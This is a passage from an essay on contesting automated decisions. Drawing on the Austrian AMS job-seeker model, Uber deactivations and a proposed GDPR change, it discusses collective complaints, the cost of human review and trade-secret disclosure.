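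Successful complaints may also leave a faulty rule in place. If an Austrian adviser moved one job seeker out of the low group, the model would still have given the next person with the same data a low rating. The AMS already planned to track advisers' corrections to catch those who never made any, and it could have used the same records to check the model. If advisers moved up 30 of every 100 people over 50 with a low rating, but only 5 of every 100 younger people, the agency would have reason to investigate how the model treated age. The advisers might be biased instead, so the agency would also need to check who later found work.

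### What rights groups and deployers want

Organisations that represent consumers and workers have a strong case for rights that do not depend on individual requests. A company could send its reasons with every serious refusal; American lenders must already either do this or offer to. Groups could bring complaints for many people at once, and a finding against a company's rule could oblige it to reopen similar cases. The Uber case supports reopening them, because stopping the practice did not help a driver who had lost income in 2019.

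Deployers answer that such rights are expensive and can stop useful projects. Kopf's complaint is fair, because by the time a court held that the AMS had acted lawfully, the ban had destroyed most of what the agency had built. Regulators could limit such losses by suspending a system's use while letting the agency keep the model and its test results until the courts decide. Deleting personal data protects people, but it is harder to find out who was right once the evidence is gone.

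Uber's own figures weaken the argument that having a person review permanent deactivations costs too much. At an hour each, one employee could review the 126 cases from 2021 in about a month. Reviewing every temporary suspension before it takes effect could cost far more and let fraud continue in the meantime. A company could reasonably prefer to suspend these drivers first and review the decision within a day, if the law allows it and the company pays drivers for suspensions it reverses.

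In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to the GDPR that favours deployers. It would rewrite the ban on automated decisions as a set of conditions under which they are permitted, and make clear that a company may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text. Companies would know more clearly when they can do without a human reviewer. People affected by their decisions would then depend more on the reasons they receive, since in many cases no human would have reviewed the decision before it took effect.

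Secrecy is harder to assess, because disclosure would harm some organisations more than others. A credit agency sells its formula to clients who could copy it, while the AMS had no competitors and published weights without obvious harm to its work. The EU court's procedure for trade secrets protects formulas well enough. To defend its policy, a company would have to disclose its aims, its thresholds and the errors it is willing to accept, which it has much less reason to hide than its formula.
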